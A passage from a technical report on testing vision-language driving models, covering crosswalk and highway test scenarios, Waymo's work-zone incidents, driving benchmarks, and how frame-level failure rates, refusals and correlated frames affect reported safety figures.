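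The plain setting has little to distract a VLM, but it also lacks the context that the language model is supposed to help with, such as a school sign or a ball rolling into the road. A VLM may even recognise the mannequin as a mannequin, so testers should look for this in its reasoning trace. They also need to know which component braked, because the official tests measure how the whole car performs, and a conventional AEB system could stop a car whose driving model had planned to continue.

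NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, also publishes star ratings. According to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, published in September 2026, 102 models from ten manufacturers met the new pedestrian criteria for 2027 models. The tests strike the bonnet, windscreen area and bumper with dummy heads and legs to measure how badly a pedestrian would be hurt. They don't test whether the car would have avoided the collision. NHTSA evaluates pedestrian AEB separately, among its crash avoidance technologies.

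### Crosswalk situations that need their own scenarios

In the official crossing tests, the pedestrian is already on a collision course and the car only has to react, whereas a careful driver acts earlier. German law, for example, requires drivers to let pedestrians cross at a zebra crossing if they recognisably want to, even if they are still on the pavement.

Suppose a woman stands at the kerb, 1.5 m from the edge of the car's path. If she starts walking at 5 km/h, she reaches the path in 1.1 s. With a half-second delay and braking at 6 m/s², a car travelling faster than about 25 km/h cannot stop in time if she steps out at the worst moment. A model's plan to pass her at 40 km/h is therefore unsafe, but in most runs she stays at the kerb, and a test that counts only collisions would score those runs as successes. The tester therefore has to set a maximum approach speed. The test also has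 to include people standing at the kerb for another reason, such as waiting for a bus, because otherwise a model could pass the test by slowing for everyone on the pavement.

The US rule doesn't test turns across a crosswalk. Euro NCAP does, with the pedestrian walking in either direction, but without other traffic. On a real street, a driver turning across oncoming cars has to watch for a gap in traffic and for people on the crosswalk at the same time. A scenario for a driving model should include both, since a model could react correctly to each one alone and still accelerate through a gap toward a pedestrian.

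The official crossing tests use a single pedestrian. In a group, a second person can follow a few steps behind the first, and a model that treats the crosswalk as clear once the first has passed will start moving too early. The time between the two pedestrians is the important parameter, so a tester might vary it from half a second to four seconds and record when the ego vehicle starts moving.

Both official programmes test occlusion only with parked vehicles. A more dangerous case occurs on roads with two lanes in the same direction, when a van in the next lane has stopped to let someone cross. The stopped van is a clue that someone may be in front of it, but tests with parked vehicles do not show whether a model uses that clue. Safe2Drive, a benchmark for driving models, has 15 scenarios with occlusion and 10 with jaywalkers, compared with 75 in work zones.

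Signals add rules that can conflict with each other. The light may be green for the car while a late pedestrian is still crossing, or a police officer may wave traffic through a red light. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles in November, partly because they had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals. A tester could write a scenario in which an officer holds up a palm at a crosswalk while the light is green, with a counterfactual version in which the officer is facing the other way and talking to someone.

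### Highway scenarios

On a highway, the hazard is usually another vehicle or an object, and the car's own lane change can help avoid a collision or contribute to one.

| Scenario | Main parameters | Examples in official tests |
|---|---|---|
| Leader brakes hard | speed, gap, leader's deceleration | Euro NCAP, up to 130 km/h; US rule, 50 and 80 km/h |
| Stopped car in lane | speed, overlap with the lane | Euro NCAP, up to 80 km/h; US rule, up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |
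| Cut-in | closing speed, gap, sideways speed | UN Regulation 157 |
| Cut-out revealing a stopped car | gap to leader, distance at which the leader leaves the lane | UN Regulation 157 |
| Merge | ramp length, traffic speed, size of gaps | no test in the US rule or Euro NCAP's frontal protocol |
| Work zone | signs, cone spacing, closed lanes, workers | no test in the US rule or Euro NCAP's frontal protocol |
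| Debris | size, material, position | US rule, as a false-alarm test with a steel plate |
| Barrier | distance, heading, road curvature | UN Regulation 157, as part of lane keeping |

In Euro NCAP's hard-braking test, both cars travel at the same speed $v$, one second apart, and the leader brakes at 4 m/s². If the ego vehicle brakes equally hard after a delay $t$, the gap shrinks by $v\,t$. The gap starts at $v \times 1$ s, so the delay can be up to one second at any speed. Several of the VLAs that Huang and colleagues timed take about that long for inference alone. Harder braking allows a longer delay but may leave traffic behind too little time to react. Euro NCAP does not normally drive this test above 100 km/h because of the limits of the target platforms, so the manufacturer has to provide a simulation or its own track data for higher speeds.

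A cut-out is harder because the vehicle ahead hides the hazard. Suppose the ego vehicle is travelling at 85 km/h, 1.5 s (35 m) behind a van that is 5 m long, and the van changes lanes 20 m before a stopped car. The stopped car appears 60 m ahead of the ego vehicle, which needs 58 m to stop and so has less than a tenth of a second to spare. With a two-second gap to the van, it would have about 0.6 s. This scenario therefore also tests whether the model was following at a sensible distance before the van changed lanes, unless the tester fixes the gap in advance.

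Merging scenarios need a criterion other than collisions, because a model can avoid every collision by stopping at the end of the ramp, which leaves the car stationary next to fast traffic. A useful scenario scores how fast the ego vehicle joins and how hard the car behind has to brake. It also needs traffic that responds to the ego vehicle, since cars replayed from a recording won't make room.

Debris tests have to include harmless objects, because a car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind. The US rule includes a similar test in which the car drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and AEB must add less than 0.25 g of deceleration. Distant debris can also be too small for the camera to resolve. In an image 448 pixels wide that covers 120 degrees, a 30 cm object at 80 m is less than one pixel across. If the model doesn't react to it,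 the image may not have contained enough information, so the tester should check whether the system also has a telephoto camera before calling this a reasoning failure.

In a barrier scenario, the tester should start some runs with the car centred in its lane and others with a small heading error, because staying in the lane and correcting a drift are different tasks.

### The reference driver for cut-ins

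UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It originally applied up to 60 km/h, and an amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h. Its tests include keeping the lane, responding to a blocked lane, and responding when the vehicle ahead brakes, another vehicle cuts in, or the vehicle ahead leaves the lane.

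No system can avoid every cut-in, so the regulation defines which ones it has to handle. The system must avoid the collision if, when the other car's front wheel is 0.3 m past the lane marking,

$$\text{TTC} > \frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2 \times 6\ \text{m/s}^2} + 0.35\ \text{s},$$

where $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the closing speed. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 s before that point. For a closing speed of 30 km/h, the limit is 1.04 s, or a gap of 8.7 m. A system with a half-second delay that waited until that point to react would have to brake at 7.7 m/s². A system with a delay of more than 1.04 s would hit the other car before its brakes acted, unless it had already responded to the sideways movement.

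The "careful and competent human driver" simulated in the same regulation reacts to an earlier cue, noticing the cut-in when the other car is more than 0.375 m from the centre of its lane. The simulated driver then takes 0.4 s to judge the risk and another 0.75 s to start braking. At a closing speed of 30 km/h, the gap shrinks by about 16.5 m during the delay and the braking. If the simulated driver would have crashed too, the regulation treats the collision as unpreventable.

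This reference driver gives testers a defensible way to exclude runs in which a collision can't reasonably be avoided. It is less useful as a target for driving models, because all it does is brake once the other car has started to move over. A good human driver often anticipates the cut-in, for instance by noticing that the other lane ends or that a lorry is blocking it, and slows down in advance. Developers hope that language models will help driving systems do the same. To test this, the scenario has to show the cause of the lane change, and the tester has to record when the ego vehicle first slowed.

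### The Waymo freeway closures as a scenario

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, effective 11 November 2026. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, on Interstate 280, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were running a traffic break, in which police hold back all lanes. A DMV spokesperson, quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, cited "recurring incursions" into zones with workers and equipment.

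"Recurring" refers to events in the spring. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes six events in Phoenix in April, in which Waymo cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones*, the filing attributed the behavior to the cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo paused freeway rides and planned a software update. It began to resume the rides in Phoenix on 29 July (Engadget, *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, 2026), a little over three months before the incursion at Burlingame.

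The spring events call for two different scenarios. In Phoenix the cars did not recognise the closure, so a tester can reproduce the problem with signs and an empty ramp. In the Bay Area the closure was only part of the problem, and a test with only cones might well have gone smoothly, so the scenario needs a second hazard that makes the closed lane look like an escape route.

The cones do little to physically keep a car out of the closed lane. Under the US Manual on Uniform Traffic Control Devices, the maximum spacing in feet between cones along a closed lane is twice the speed limit in miles per hour. At 65 mph (105 km/h) that is 130 feet (40 m), so a planner that checks only for free space will find plenty between two cones. A driver has to understand that a row of separate objects means the lane is closed.

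The Bay Area case could be written as follows. The ranges are illustrative.

| Parameter | Range | One concrete run |
|---|---|---|
| Ego speed | 70 to 105 km/h | 100 km/h |
| Cone spacing | 10 to 40 m | 40 m |
| Closure signs | visible, partly blocked, missing | visible |
| Second hazard | none, braking car, merging lorry | car ahead brakes at 4 m/s² |
| Gap to the car ahead | 1 to 3 s | 2 s |
| Light | day, night, night with flashing lights | night |
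| Distance from the entry point to the first worker | 50 to 300 m | 150 m |

The ego vehicle passes if it stays out of the closed lane and does not hit the car ahead. It can do both in this run because a two-second gap lets it match the leader's braking even after a delay of almost two seconds. If it enters the closure, it needs 78 m to stop from 100 km/h, so it has about 2.6 s before it can no longer stop for the first worker. The tester should record the incursion even if the ego vehicle then stops safely. A counterfactual version puts the same cones on the hard shoulder and leaves the lane open, to catch a model that avoids any lane near a cone.

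The I-280 incident needs its own scenario, in which a patrol car weaves slowly across all lanes and the space beside it looks free. The correct action is to stay behind the patrol car. The geometry of the scene doesn't indicate this, so the scenario is a good test of whether a language model uses its general knowledge when driving.

None of these incursions caused a collision or injury, so none would appear in a collision count. Waymo also points out that its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. That can be true even if the cars repeatedly fail in one kind of freeway scenario, because the figure is an average over millions of miles, many of them on city streets. The case is not evidence about VLMs in particular, since a VLM is only one part of Waymo's system.

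### Where scenarios come from

Test scenarios traditionally come from crash statistics, so testing focuses on situations known to hurt people. The Euro NCAP types (a child behind a parked car, a stationary car ahead) are familiar from these records. But the records mostly describe the mistakes of human drivers, who get tired, look at their phones and react late. Scenarios based on them may therefore leave out failures specific to a driving model, such as driving between cones at full speed because the car in front has braked, which a sober human is unlikely to do.

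Driving logs record real streets and traffic but few dangerous situations. The nuScenes recordings, for instance, contain no collisions. In *NeuroNCAP*, Ljungbergh, Tonderski and colleagues (2024) edited these recordings to create collision scenarios. They chose 14 of the 150 validation sequences, built a renderer for each, and inserted a vehicle that would hit the ego vehicle after about four seconds if neither changed course. The inserted vehicle is either stationary, oncoming in the ego lane, or crossing from the side. Small random changes to its position, rotation and speed yield 100 runs per scenario. The oncoming case usefully complements braking tests because braking alone only reduces the impact speed, so the model has to steer.

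NeuroNCAP has no pedestrians, because its renderer can only handle rigid objects. This is a bias that comes from the tool, and it is easy to overlook in a benchmark named after a programme with many pedestrian tests. Its score also needs care. A run earns 5 points without a collision and otherwise

$$4 \times \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{v_i}{v_r}\right),$$

where $v_i$ is the impact speed and $v_r$ the impact speed if the model had done nothing. An average of 2.5 could mean that half the runs ended without a collision and half at full impact speed. It could also mean that every run ended in a collision at 37.5% of that speed.

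Experts can write scenarios that are missing from both crash records and logs. Bench2Drive (2024), a benchmark in the CARLA simulator, has 44 scenario types with five short routes each, including pedestrians who emerge from between parked cars, highway cut-ins and roadworks. Each route isolates one situation, which makes failures easier to diagnose. But experts only write scenarios they think of, and developers then optimise for those scenarios. In CarExpert's *Euro NCAP to stop automakers gaming crash tests with real world testing*, Euro NCAP's Michiel van Ratingen acknowledges this about his own programme, saying testers need to "step away from those single point optimisations".

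Generative tools reduce the work experts must do to design scenarios. *Gen-NCAP*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, describes a simulator in which a tester types a description, one model generates the object and a VLM decides where to place it. The benchmark has 300 interactive scenarios of eight types. However, if the VLM placing the objects and the driving model being tested have learned the same idea of where dangerous objects appear, the test may leave out the places where the driving model is weakest.

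An automatic search varies the parameters, runs the model and moves towards combinations that produce failures. It can find weaknesses that testers didn't anticipate, but without constraints it also finds impossible tasks. In the hidden-child test, a search rewarded for collisions would quickly settle on 50 km/h and a slippery road, where the collision is unavoidable. Testers therefore have to reject unavoidable collisions, as well as pedestrians who move in ways that people don't. Even then, the share of runs that fail doesn't estimate the failure rate in ordinary driving, because the search favours scenarios that cause failures.

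### Coverage

Scenario coverage is the extent to which a set of tests represents the situations that a system will meet. A simple measure is

$$C = \sum_i p_i\,c_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of real encounters that belong to type $i$ and $c_i$ is the fraction of that type's parameter combinations that the tester has run. The result depends heavily on the choice of $p_i$. Suppose 95% of a car's crosswalk encounters involve a pedestrian in full view and 5% involve a hidden one. Testing only the visible pedestrians, in every combination, gives a coverage of 95%. If hidden pedestrians account for 40% of the serious crashes and the tester weights by those instead, coverage is 60%.

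Neither figure accounts for scenario types missing from the catalogue. In early 2026, tests could have fully covered a catalogue that had no scenario combining cones with a braking car, and still missed the Bay Area failure. Coverage is therefore most useful for finding missing combinations of known parameters, such as a hidden pedestrian at night, which the US rule does not test.

### How much evidence exists at highway speed?

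There is very little highway testing of driving models. *ReactBench-AD* covers speeds of only 5 to 40 km/h. The distances and required decelerations in the stopped-vehicle tests by Cercola and colleagues imply speeds of no more than about 30 km/h. NeuroNCAP uses nuScenes, which consists of urban driving, and Huang and colleagues' full-size car stayed at or below 14 km/h. Fernandez and colleagues include a highway approach at 85 km/h, and Bench2Drive has highway scenarios in a simulator. Euro NCAP's tests go up to 130 km/h, but they cover the braking systems of production cars rather than driving models.

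Results from low-speed tests do not carry over to highway speeds. With the same delay and braking, a car needs 10 m to stop from 30 km/h and 109 m from 120 km/h, so the model has to recognise a hazard at roughly eleven times the distance, where it appears correspondingly smaller in the image. A model that brakes reliably for a stationary car at 30 km/h may detect it too late at 120 km/h.

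## What counts as a failure in a frame, and what does the failure rate mean?

Each run of a scenario gives the tester a series of frames and an output from the model for each one. The frame-level failure rate is the share of scored frames in which the output is unsafe:

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{F_i} e_{ij}\,f_{ij}}{\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{F_i} e_{ij}}$$

$N$ is the number of approaches, and $F_i$ is the number of frames in approach $i$. For frame $j$ of approach $i$, the tester sets $e_{ij}$ to 1 if the frame is eligible for scoring and $f_{ij}$ to 1 if the model's output is unsafe. Each is otherwise 0. If 20 approaches have five eligible frames each and the model fails in eight of those 100 frames, the failure rate is 8%.

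Two testers can get very different failure rates from the same recordings because each must choose which frames to include and what makes an output unsafe.

### Which frames to score

Suppose a model recommends keeping the current speed in all five frames of the crosswalk window, so the car hits the pedestrian. If the tester scores only those five frames, the failure rate is 100%. If the tester instead scores the last 25 seconds of the approach at two frames per second, there are 50 frames, and the first 45 might show an empty road. The model gets those 45 right because there is nothing to do, so the failure rate falls to 10%. Another 50 frames of empty road would lower it to 5%, even though the car still hits the pedestrian.

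Scoring can also end too late. Fernandez and colleagues score frames from the moment a roadside image becomes visible until the car has passed it. At a constant 30 km/h, a car covers the last 30 m in 3.6 seconds, which gives eight frames at half-second intervals. By the last three, the car can no longer stop in time. On recorded input, a model that failed only in those three would have a failure rate of 37.5%, even though its first five outputs would have stopped the car.

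*A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models* (Luo, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tests driving models on 200 simulated approaches in which a pedestrian walks out from behind a parked vehicle. It scores only the frames from half a second before she becomes visible through the braking phase, for a total of 1,089 frames, or five to six per approach. The researchers left out cases in which she would be under 50 pixels tall when she appears, or in which their rule-based reference driver would have to brake harder than 8 m/s².

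Those exclusions are sensible, but the first scored frame in each approach is questionable. The pedestrian is still hidden, so the image is identical to the counterfactual version without her. A model could fail that frame by planning to continue at 4 m/s, the speed at which the reference driver passes the parked vehicle. Up to 200 of the 1,089 frames are like this. Reporting two rates would be better, because these frames measure caution near a parked vehicle, while the later ones measure the response to a visible person.

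### What the model should have done

The simplest rule lists safe and unsafe actions for each scenario. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2025) classifies "brake" as safe at the crosswalk and "accelerate" or "maintain speed" as unsafe. In its highway scenario, which has a concrete barrier on the right, "maintain speed" and "accelerate" are safe and any right turn is unsafe.

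Such lists are easy to apply, but they ignore timing, even though "maintain speed" is not yet dangerous in the first crosswalk frame. The highway list also omits hard braking for no reason.

Fernandez and colleagues use a narrower rule in their comparison of three VLMs. They count only the frames in which a model recommends the action that a misleading roadside image was meant to produce. If that action is "accelerate", a recommendation to maintain speed does not count as a failure, even though the car would still hit the pedestrian.

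When the model outputs a trajectory, the tester can instead check whether the car would hit the pedestrian. Luo and colleagues move a car-sized rectangle, 4.7 by 1.9 m, along the planned path and represent the pedestrian as a circle with a radius of 0.3 m. They check every tenth of a second and count the plan as unsafe if the two shapes touch at any check. This method needs no list of correct actions, but the result depends on how far ahead the model plans. AutoVLA plans five seconds ahead, ReCogDrive four, and LAW, a planner without language, three. The three failure rates are not strictly comparable because a longer plan allows more time for a collision.

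Any rule that penalises only driving on will favour a model that does not move. LAW's original version produced a colliding plan in just 3.3% of scored frames. But in the counterfactual scenes without a pedestrian, it braked unnecessarily in every scored frame, and its plans covered only 11% of the reference driver's distance. Testers should therefore publish the rate of unnecessary braking alongside the failure rate.

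### Missed objects, wrong recommendations and colliding plans

In a single frame, a model can leave the pedestrian out of its description, recommend the wrong action, or plan a path that hits the pedestrian. Each of these failures has its own rate, and a low rate for one does not guarantee a low rate for another.

Fernandez and colleagues measured the first two separately. Without any misleading image, the three VLMs left the pedestrian out of 5.4 to 10.3% of their crosswalk descriptions. They recommended an inappropriate action in 3.8 to 6.3% of frames, though these figures are not split by scenario. LeapVAD left the pedestrian out least often but had the highest rate of inappropriate actions.

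Many missed objects don't matter for safety, such as a parked car on the other side of the road. Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues (2022), in *MTBF Model for AVs*, therefore count a perception error only if it changes the safety decision. For a car following another, that means

$$d_{\text{perceived}} > d_{\text{required}} > d_{\text{real}}.$$

If the car needs a gap of 58 m and the real gap is 50 m, perceiving the gap as 70 m is a failure because the system will not brake. Perceiving it as 55 m is also wrong, but this does not count as a failure because the system still brakes.

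### Judging free text

Calculating a failure rate requires scoring each text response as a pass or a fail. The most reproducible method is to ask for a fixed answer. Brusnicki, Piccinini and Betz (2026), in *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?*, gave more than 25 general-purpose VLMs, mostly from 2024 and 2025, seven multiple-choice questions about each driving scene. The models could explain themselves at any length, but the scoring program read only a line of letters at the end. This makes scoring easy and consistent, but it gives no credit for a correct explanation followed by the wrong letter.

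The order of the options may also matter. *Probing the Reliability of Driving VLMs* (2026) tests whether models stay consistent when the researchers repeat a query or shuffle the options. A tester who asks each question once, in one order, cannot tell a mistake about the scene from a habit of choosing the first option.

Keyword matching works on ordinary prose but makes crude mistakes. Fernandez and colleagues decide whether a model noticed the pedestrian by searching its description for words such as "pedestrian", "person", "walker" and "crossing". A plain keyword search would count "there is no pedestrian ahead" and "the crossing is clear" as detections, and "a woman is stepping off the kerb" as a miss.

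Another language model can handle such sentences better, but its own errors enter the failure rate. If the judge wrongly flags a share $\alpha$ of safe outputs and misses a share $\beta$ of unsafe ones, the measured rate is

$$m = p\,(1-\beta) + (1-p)\,\alpha.$$

With a true failure rate of 5%, $\alpha$ = 3% and $\beta$ = 10%, the tester would measure 7.4%, and almost two in five of the reported failures would be the judge's mistakes. False alarms matter most when failures are rare, because there are more safe outputs to misjudge. Human reviewers should therefore label a sample of the outputs, including ones the judge called safe, to estimate $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

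### Refusals and unreadable outputs

Some models decline to answer questions about driving. Brusnicki and colleagues excluded Gemini-2.5-Pro because it refused more than 90% of the time. GPT-4o often chose "none of the above" and scored 42%, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini scored 55%. These scores measure correct answers rather than safe actions, but they show that how a test counts refusals can affect which model looks better.

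Suppose a model gives 66 safe outputs, 4 unsafe outputs and 30 refusals across 100 frames. Its failure rate is 4% if refusals count as safe, 5.7% if the tester leaves them out and 34% if they count as failures.

Leaving refusals out of a driving model's failure rate is hard to justify, because the car is still moving and has to do something, usually follow its previous plan or switch to a fallback. A fallback that stops the car may be safe at a crosswalk but dangerous in the fast lane of a highway. Unless the tests also cover the fallback, a refusal inside the critical decision window should count as a failure. The same applies to text that breaks off before giving an action and to an answer that arrives too late to use. Publishing the number of refusals lets readers recalculate the rate under another rule.

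### How often to take a frame

A test report should state both the time between the images within a query and the time between queries. In the tests by Brusnicki and colleagues, accuracy was 59.2% when the images in a query were one second apart and 50.7% when they were 0.2 seconds apart, probably because widely spaced images show more change. But four images taken one second apart cover three seconds, and a pedestrian who stepped out half a second ago would be on the road only in the last image. The spacing that gives the best average accuracy may therefore be a poor choice for detecting sudden hazards.

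The time covered by a run of failing frames depends on the interval between queries. Three failing frames in a row represent about 1.5 seconds at two queries per second, but only 0.3 seconds at ten. Uneven sampling also gives closely sampled moments more weight in the failure rate. Luo and colleagues query the model when the pedestrian appears, a quarter of a second later and again at half a second, so that first half second accounts for a large part of their rate.

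### Pooling frames or averaging approaches

The formula at the start of this section pools all eligible frames, so long approaches carry more weight than short ones. The alternative is to calculate a failure rate for each approach and average those:

$$\bar p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{k_i}{n_i},$$

where $k_i$ is the number of failures and $n_i$ the number of eligible frames in approach $i$. Take a slow approach with two failures in 40 frames and a fast one with four failures in four frames. Pooling gives 6/44, or 13.6%, while averaging gives 52.5%.

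Averaging over frames gives less weight to short approaches, which are often the dangerous ones because the car is fast or the pedestrian appears late. In a closed-loop test, the model also influences the number of frames. A car that creeps towards the crosswalk collects many more safe frames than one that drives straight into the pedestrian. Averaging over approaches is therefore the better main figure for most safety tests, although a single mistake in a two-frame approach then gives that approach a 50% failure rate.

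The denominator can also be ambiguous. Fernandez and colleagues' formula divides by $N \times F$, although their trials have between 8 and 12 frames. If $F$ is the average length, the formula gives the ordinary pooled rate. If $F$ were the maximum of 12 and the trials averaged 10 frames, a model that failed in every frame would have a failure rate of only 83%.

### Why the order of failures matters

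The next table shows two approaches, each with ten frames at two frames per second, that have the same failure rate. F is a failure and S is a safe output.

| Sequence | Failure rate | Longest failure run | Time to first safe response |
|---|---|---|---|
| F S F S F S F S F S | 50% | 1 frame | 0.5 s |
| F F F F F S S S S S | 50% | 5 frames | 2.5 s |

The longest failure run is the largest number of consecutive failing frames in an approach:

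$$L_i = \max\{\ell : f_{i,k} = f_{i,k+1} = \dots = f_{i,k+\ell-1} = 1 \text{ for some } k\}.$$

The time to first safe response is $(j^{*}-1)\,\Delta$, where $j^{*}$ is the first eligible frame with a safe output and $\Delta$ is the time between frames.

Both sequences can be applied to the crosswalk case, with the pedestrian 30 m ahead, a speed of 30 km/h and a half-second delay. This example assumes that each safe output makes the car brake at 6 m/s² for half a second and each failure makes it hold its speed for the same time. If the outputs alternate, the car jerks to a stop after 18 m. If the five failures come first, it would need 31 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian at about 11 km/h.

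Testers need both the longest run of failures and the time to the first safe response. A model that brakes in the first five frames and fails in the last five has a longest run of five, but the car has stopped by the time the failures begin. Approaches with no safe response must stay in the results as "never". If the tester drops them because there is no time to record, a model that fails to react in a third of approaches can appear to react quickly.

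*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) supports this with simulations of a car following another vehicle. The chance of avoiding a collision depended much more on how long the gaps in detection lasted than on the share of time the system detected the vehicle ahead. Even with a low detection rate, the car could avoid a collision if the gaps were short enough.

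### Filtering over several frames

Engineers can filter out brief errors by making the car change its action only when three consecutive frames agree. Suppose the car is driving safely in its lane and, in 5% of frames, the model recommends turning towards the barrier. If the failures are independent, the chance of at least three in a row in a ten-frame approach is

$$p^3 + 7\,(1-p)\,p^3 \approx 0.00096,$$

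or about 0.1%. The run can begin in the first frame, or after a safe output in any of the next seven. (The formula ignores the tiny chance of two separate runs.)

If the failures are instead concentrated in whole approaches, the model recommends the turn in all ten frames of one approach in 20 and in no frames of the others. The frame-level failure rate is still 5%, but the filter now allows the turn in 5% of approaches, about 50 times as many as before.

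Persistent failures are plausible because consecutive frames show the same pedestrian in the same light. Fernandez and colleagues (2025) note that many safety systems are designed on the assumption that perception errors are brief. In their later tests, misleading roadside images broke that assumption by causing runs of failures that averaged more than six frames.

The same filter can be harmful when the correct response is to brake. The car holds its speed until three consecutive frames recommend braking, which takes at least one second longer than acting on the first frame. That delay cuts the crosswalk window from 2.4 to 1.4 seconds and eliminates the 0.9-second highway window. If each frame independently had a 5% chance of failure, about 5.7% of crosswalk approaches would not contain three consecutive braking recommendations within the five-frame window. If the recommendation alternated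 from frame to frame, the filter would never let the car brake. Querying the model ten times per second would reduce the wait to 0.2 seconds, but consecutive images would be nearly identical, so an error in one would be more likely to recur in the next.

A tracker, which retains objects between frames, avoids some of this trade-off. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) analyzed an example of a car approaching a stationary vehicle at up to 40 km/h. A lidar-based detector processes ten frames per second, and the tracker drops the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses. By their calculation, a crash then becomes possible only if braking stops for another five frames, so a hazard requires at least 14 misses.

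The detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of frames, which the researchers raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If misses are independent, the chance of missing the vehicle in 14 or more frames of a 55-frame approach is about 1 in 87,000 at the 6.7% rate. At 11%, their upper bound for crowded scenes, it is about 1 in 490, so a less than twofold rise in the miss rate makes this hazard almost 180 times as likely.

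The reassuring figure assumes that misses are independent from frame to frame. Salay and colleagues point out that this assumption fails for unusual vehicles, because a detector that misses one once will probably keep missing it. If every miss lasted for a whole approach, the chance would be about 1 in 15. Both calculations use the same tracker and frame-level rate, so a tester has to measure the length of runs of consecutive misses to know which result is closer to the truth.

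### From a failed frame to a collision

If the frame-level failure rate is $p$ and each approach has $n$ frames, the share of approaches with at least one failure lies between $p$ and $np$ (or 100%, if $np$ is larger). For a 5% frame-level rate and ten frames, the share is between 5% and 50%, and about 40% if failures are independent. An approach-level failure rate therefore needs its own definition. Luo and colleagues count an approach as failed if the plan in any scored frame hits the pedestrian. This is strict, since the next plan might have corrected the mistake.

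Whether a failed frame leads to a collision depends on what happens next. The controller may receive a better plan in time, a separate emergency braking system may intervene, or the pedestrian may stop or jump back. As a rough calculation, suppose the model fails for the whole window in 5% of approaches, emergency braking misses 20% of those cases and the pedestrian fails to get clear in half of the remainder. The collision rate is then

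$$0.05 \times 0.20 \times 0.50 = 0.5\%.$$

Each factor has to describe the cases in which the earlier protections have already failed. If low sun blinds the model's camera and the emergency braking system uses the same camera, the braking system might miss 80% of those cases rather than 20%, which would raise the collision rate to 2%.

Luo and colleagues measured the first and last steps in this sequence. They trained the models further on fixed inputs, then let them control a simulated car that replanned every half second.

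| Model | Scored frames with a colliding plan | Simulated approaches with a pedestrian collision |
|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, original | 73.9% | 35.6% |
| AutoVLA, after training | 42.1% | 74.9% |
| ReCogDrive, original | 61.0% | 43.6% |
| ReCogDrive, after training | 23.5% | 9.8% |

ReCogDrive's frame-level failure rate and collision rate both fell, but AutoVLA's frame-level rate fell by almost half while its collision rate more than doubled. One likely reason AutoVLA's rates moved in opposite directions is that the open-loop test keeps the car on the reference driver's careful path. The simulated collision rate also doesn't estimate the collision rate on real roads, because the simulated pedestrian walks at a fixed speed and never reacts to the car.

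Oboril and colleagues estimate how often perception errors would cause collisions on highways. They multiply the rate of dangerous errors by the chance that such an error occurs in traffic where it could lead to a crash. From drone recordings of German highways, they calculate that about 20% of severe misses could lead to a crash. They illustrate the method with a research detector that had three severe misses in 1.4 hours of recorded driving, lasting 17 frames in total. Treating every frame as a new situation, they get one serious collision every 0.4 hours. Counting each miss once would give one every 2.4 hours. They acknowledge that treating each frame as a new situation is a weakness and plan to account for how long errors last.

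### When frame-level rates are useful

Frame-level failure rates work well for comparing two versions of a model on the same frames. If an update raises the rate from 4% to 9% in night scenes, developers have a reason to investigate before building a closed-loop test. They can make this comparison without estimating how often a failure leads to a crash, but the AutoVLA result shows that a lower rate is not enough to approve an update.

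They also help to locate a problem. After the extra training, ReCogDrive planned to slow down before reaching the parked vehicle in 63% of the relevant frames, up from 30%. To test its response to the pedestrian, the frame where she first appeared was paired with the same scene without her. The plan was at least a metre shorter with her present in only 18.5% of pairs, up from 4.5%. The model had learned to approach parked vehicles more slowly but still seldom braked for the pedestrian when she appeared. Its much lower collision rate would have hidden this weakness.

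## How uncertain is a failure rate, and how should it be reported?

An update that raises the failure rate in night scenes from 4% to 9% may have made the model worse at night in general, or only in the few approaches that happened to be in the test. Testers need an interval around each rate to judge which is more likely. The usual interval formula treats every frame as independent evidence, but frames from the same approach largely repeat one another.

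### Correlated frames

Because neighbouring frames look similar, a model's errors often persist from one to the next. *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (Marques, Fang and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges this problem in its own data, in which 40,455 frames come from only 90 simulated episodes.

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike the frames of one approach are. For two frames picked at random from the same approach,

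$$\rho = P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first fails}) - P(\text{second fails} \mid \text{first is safe}).$$

If $\rho$ is 0, the result of one frame gives no information about another frame from the same approach. If $\rho$ is 1, every approach fails in all of its frames or in none. With an overall failure rate of 75% and $\rho$ = 0.5, a frame has an 87.5% chance of failing if the other frame failed and 37.5% if the other frame was safe.

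Independent errors tend to cancel out, while correlated ones add up. With $m$ frames per approach, correlation multiplies the variance of the failure rate by the design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m-1)\,\rho.$$

Dividing the number of frames by $D$ gives the effective sample size, the number of independent frames that would carry the same information.

Take five approaches of ten frames each, with a failure rate of about 75%. If the tester treats the 50 frames as independent, the 95% interval is

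$$\pm\,1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.75 \times 0.25}{50}} = \pm\,12 \text{ percentage points}.$$

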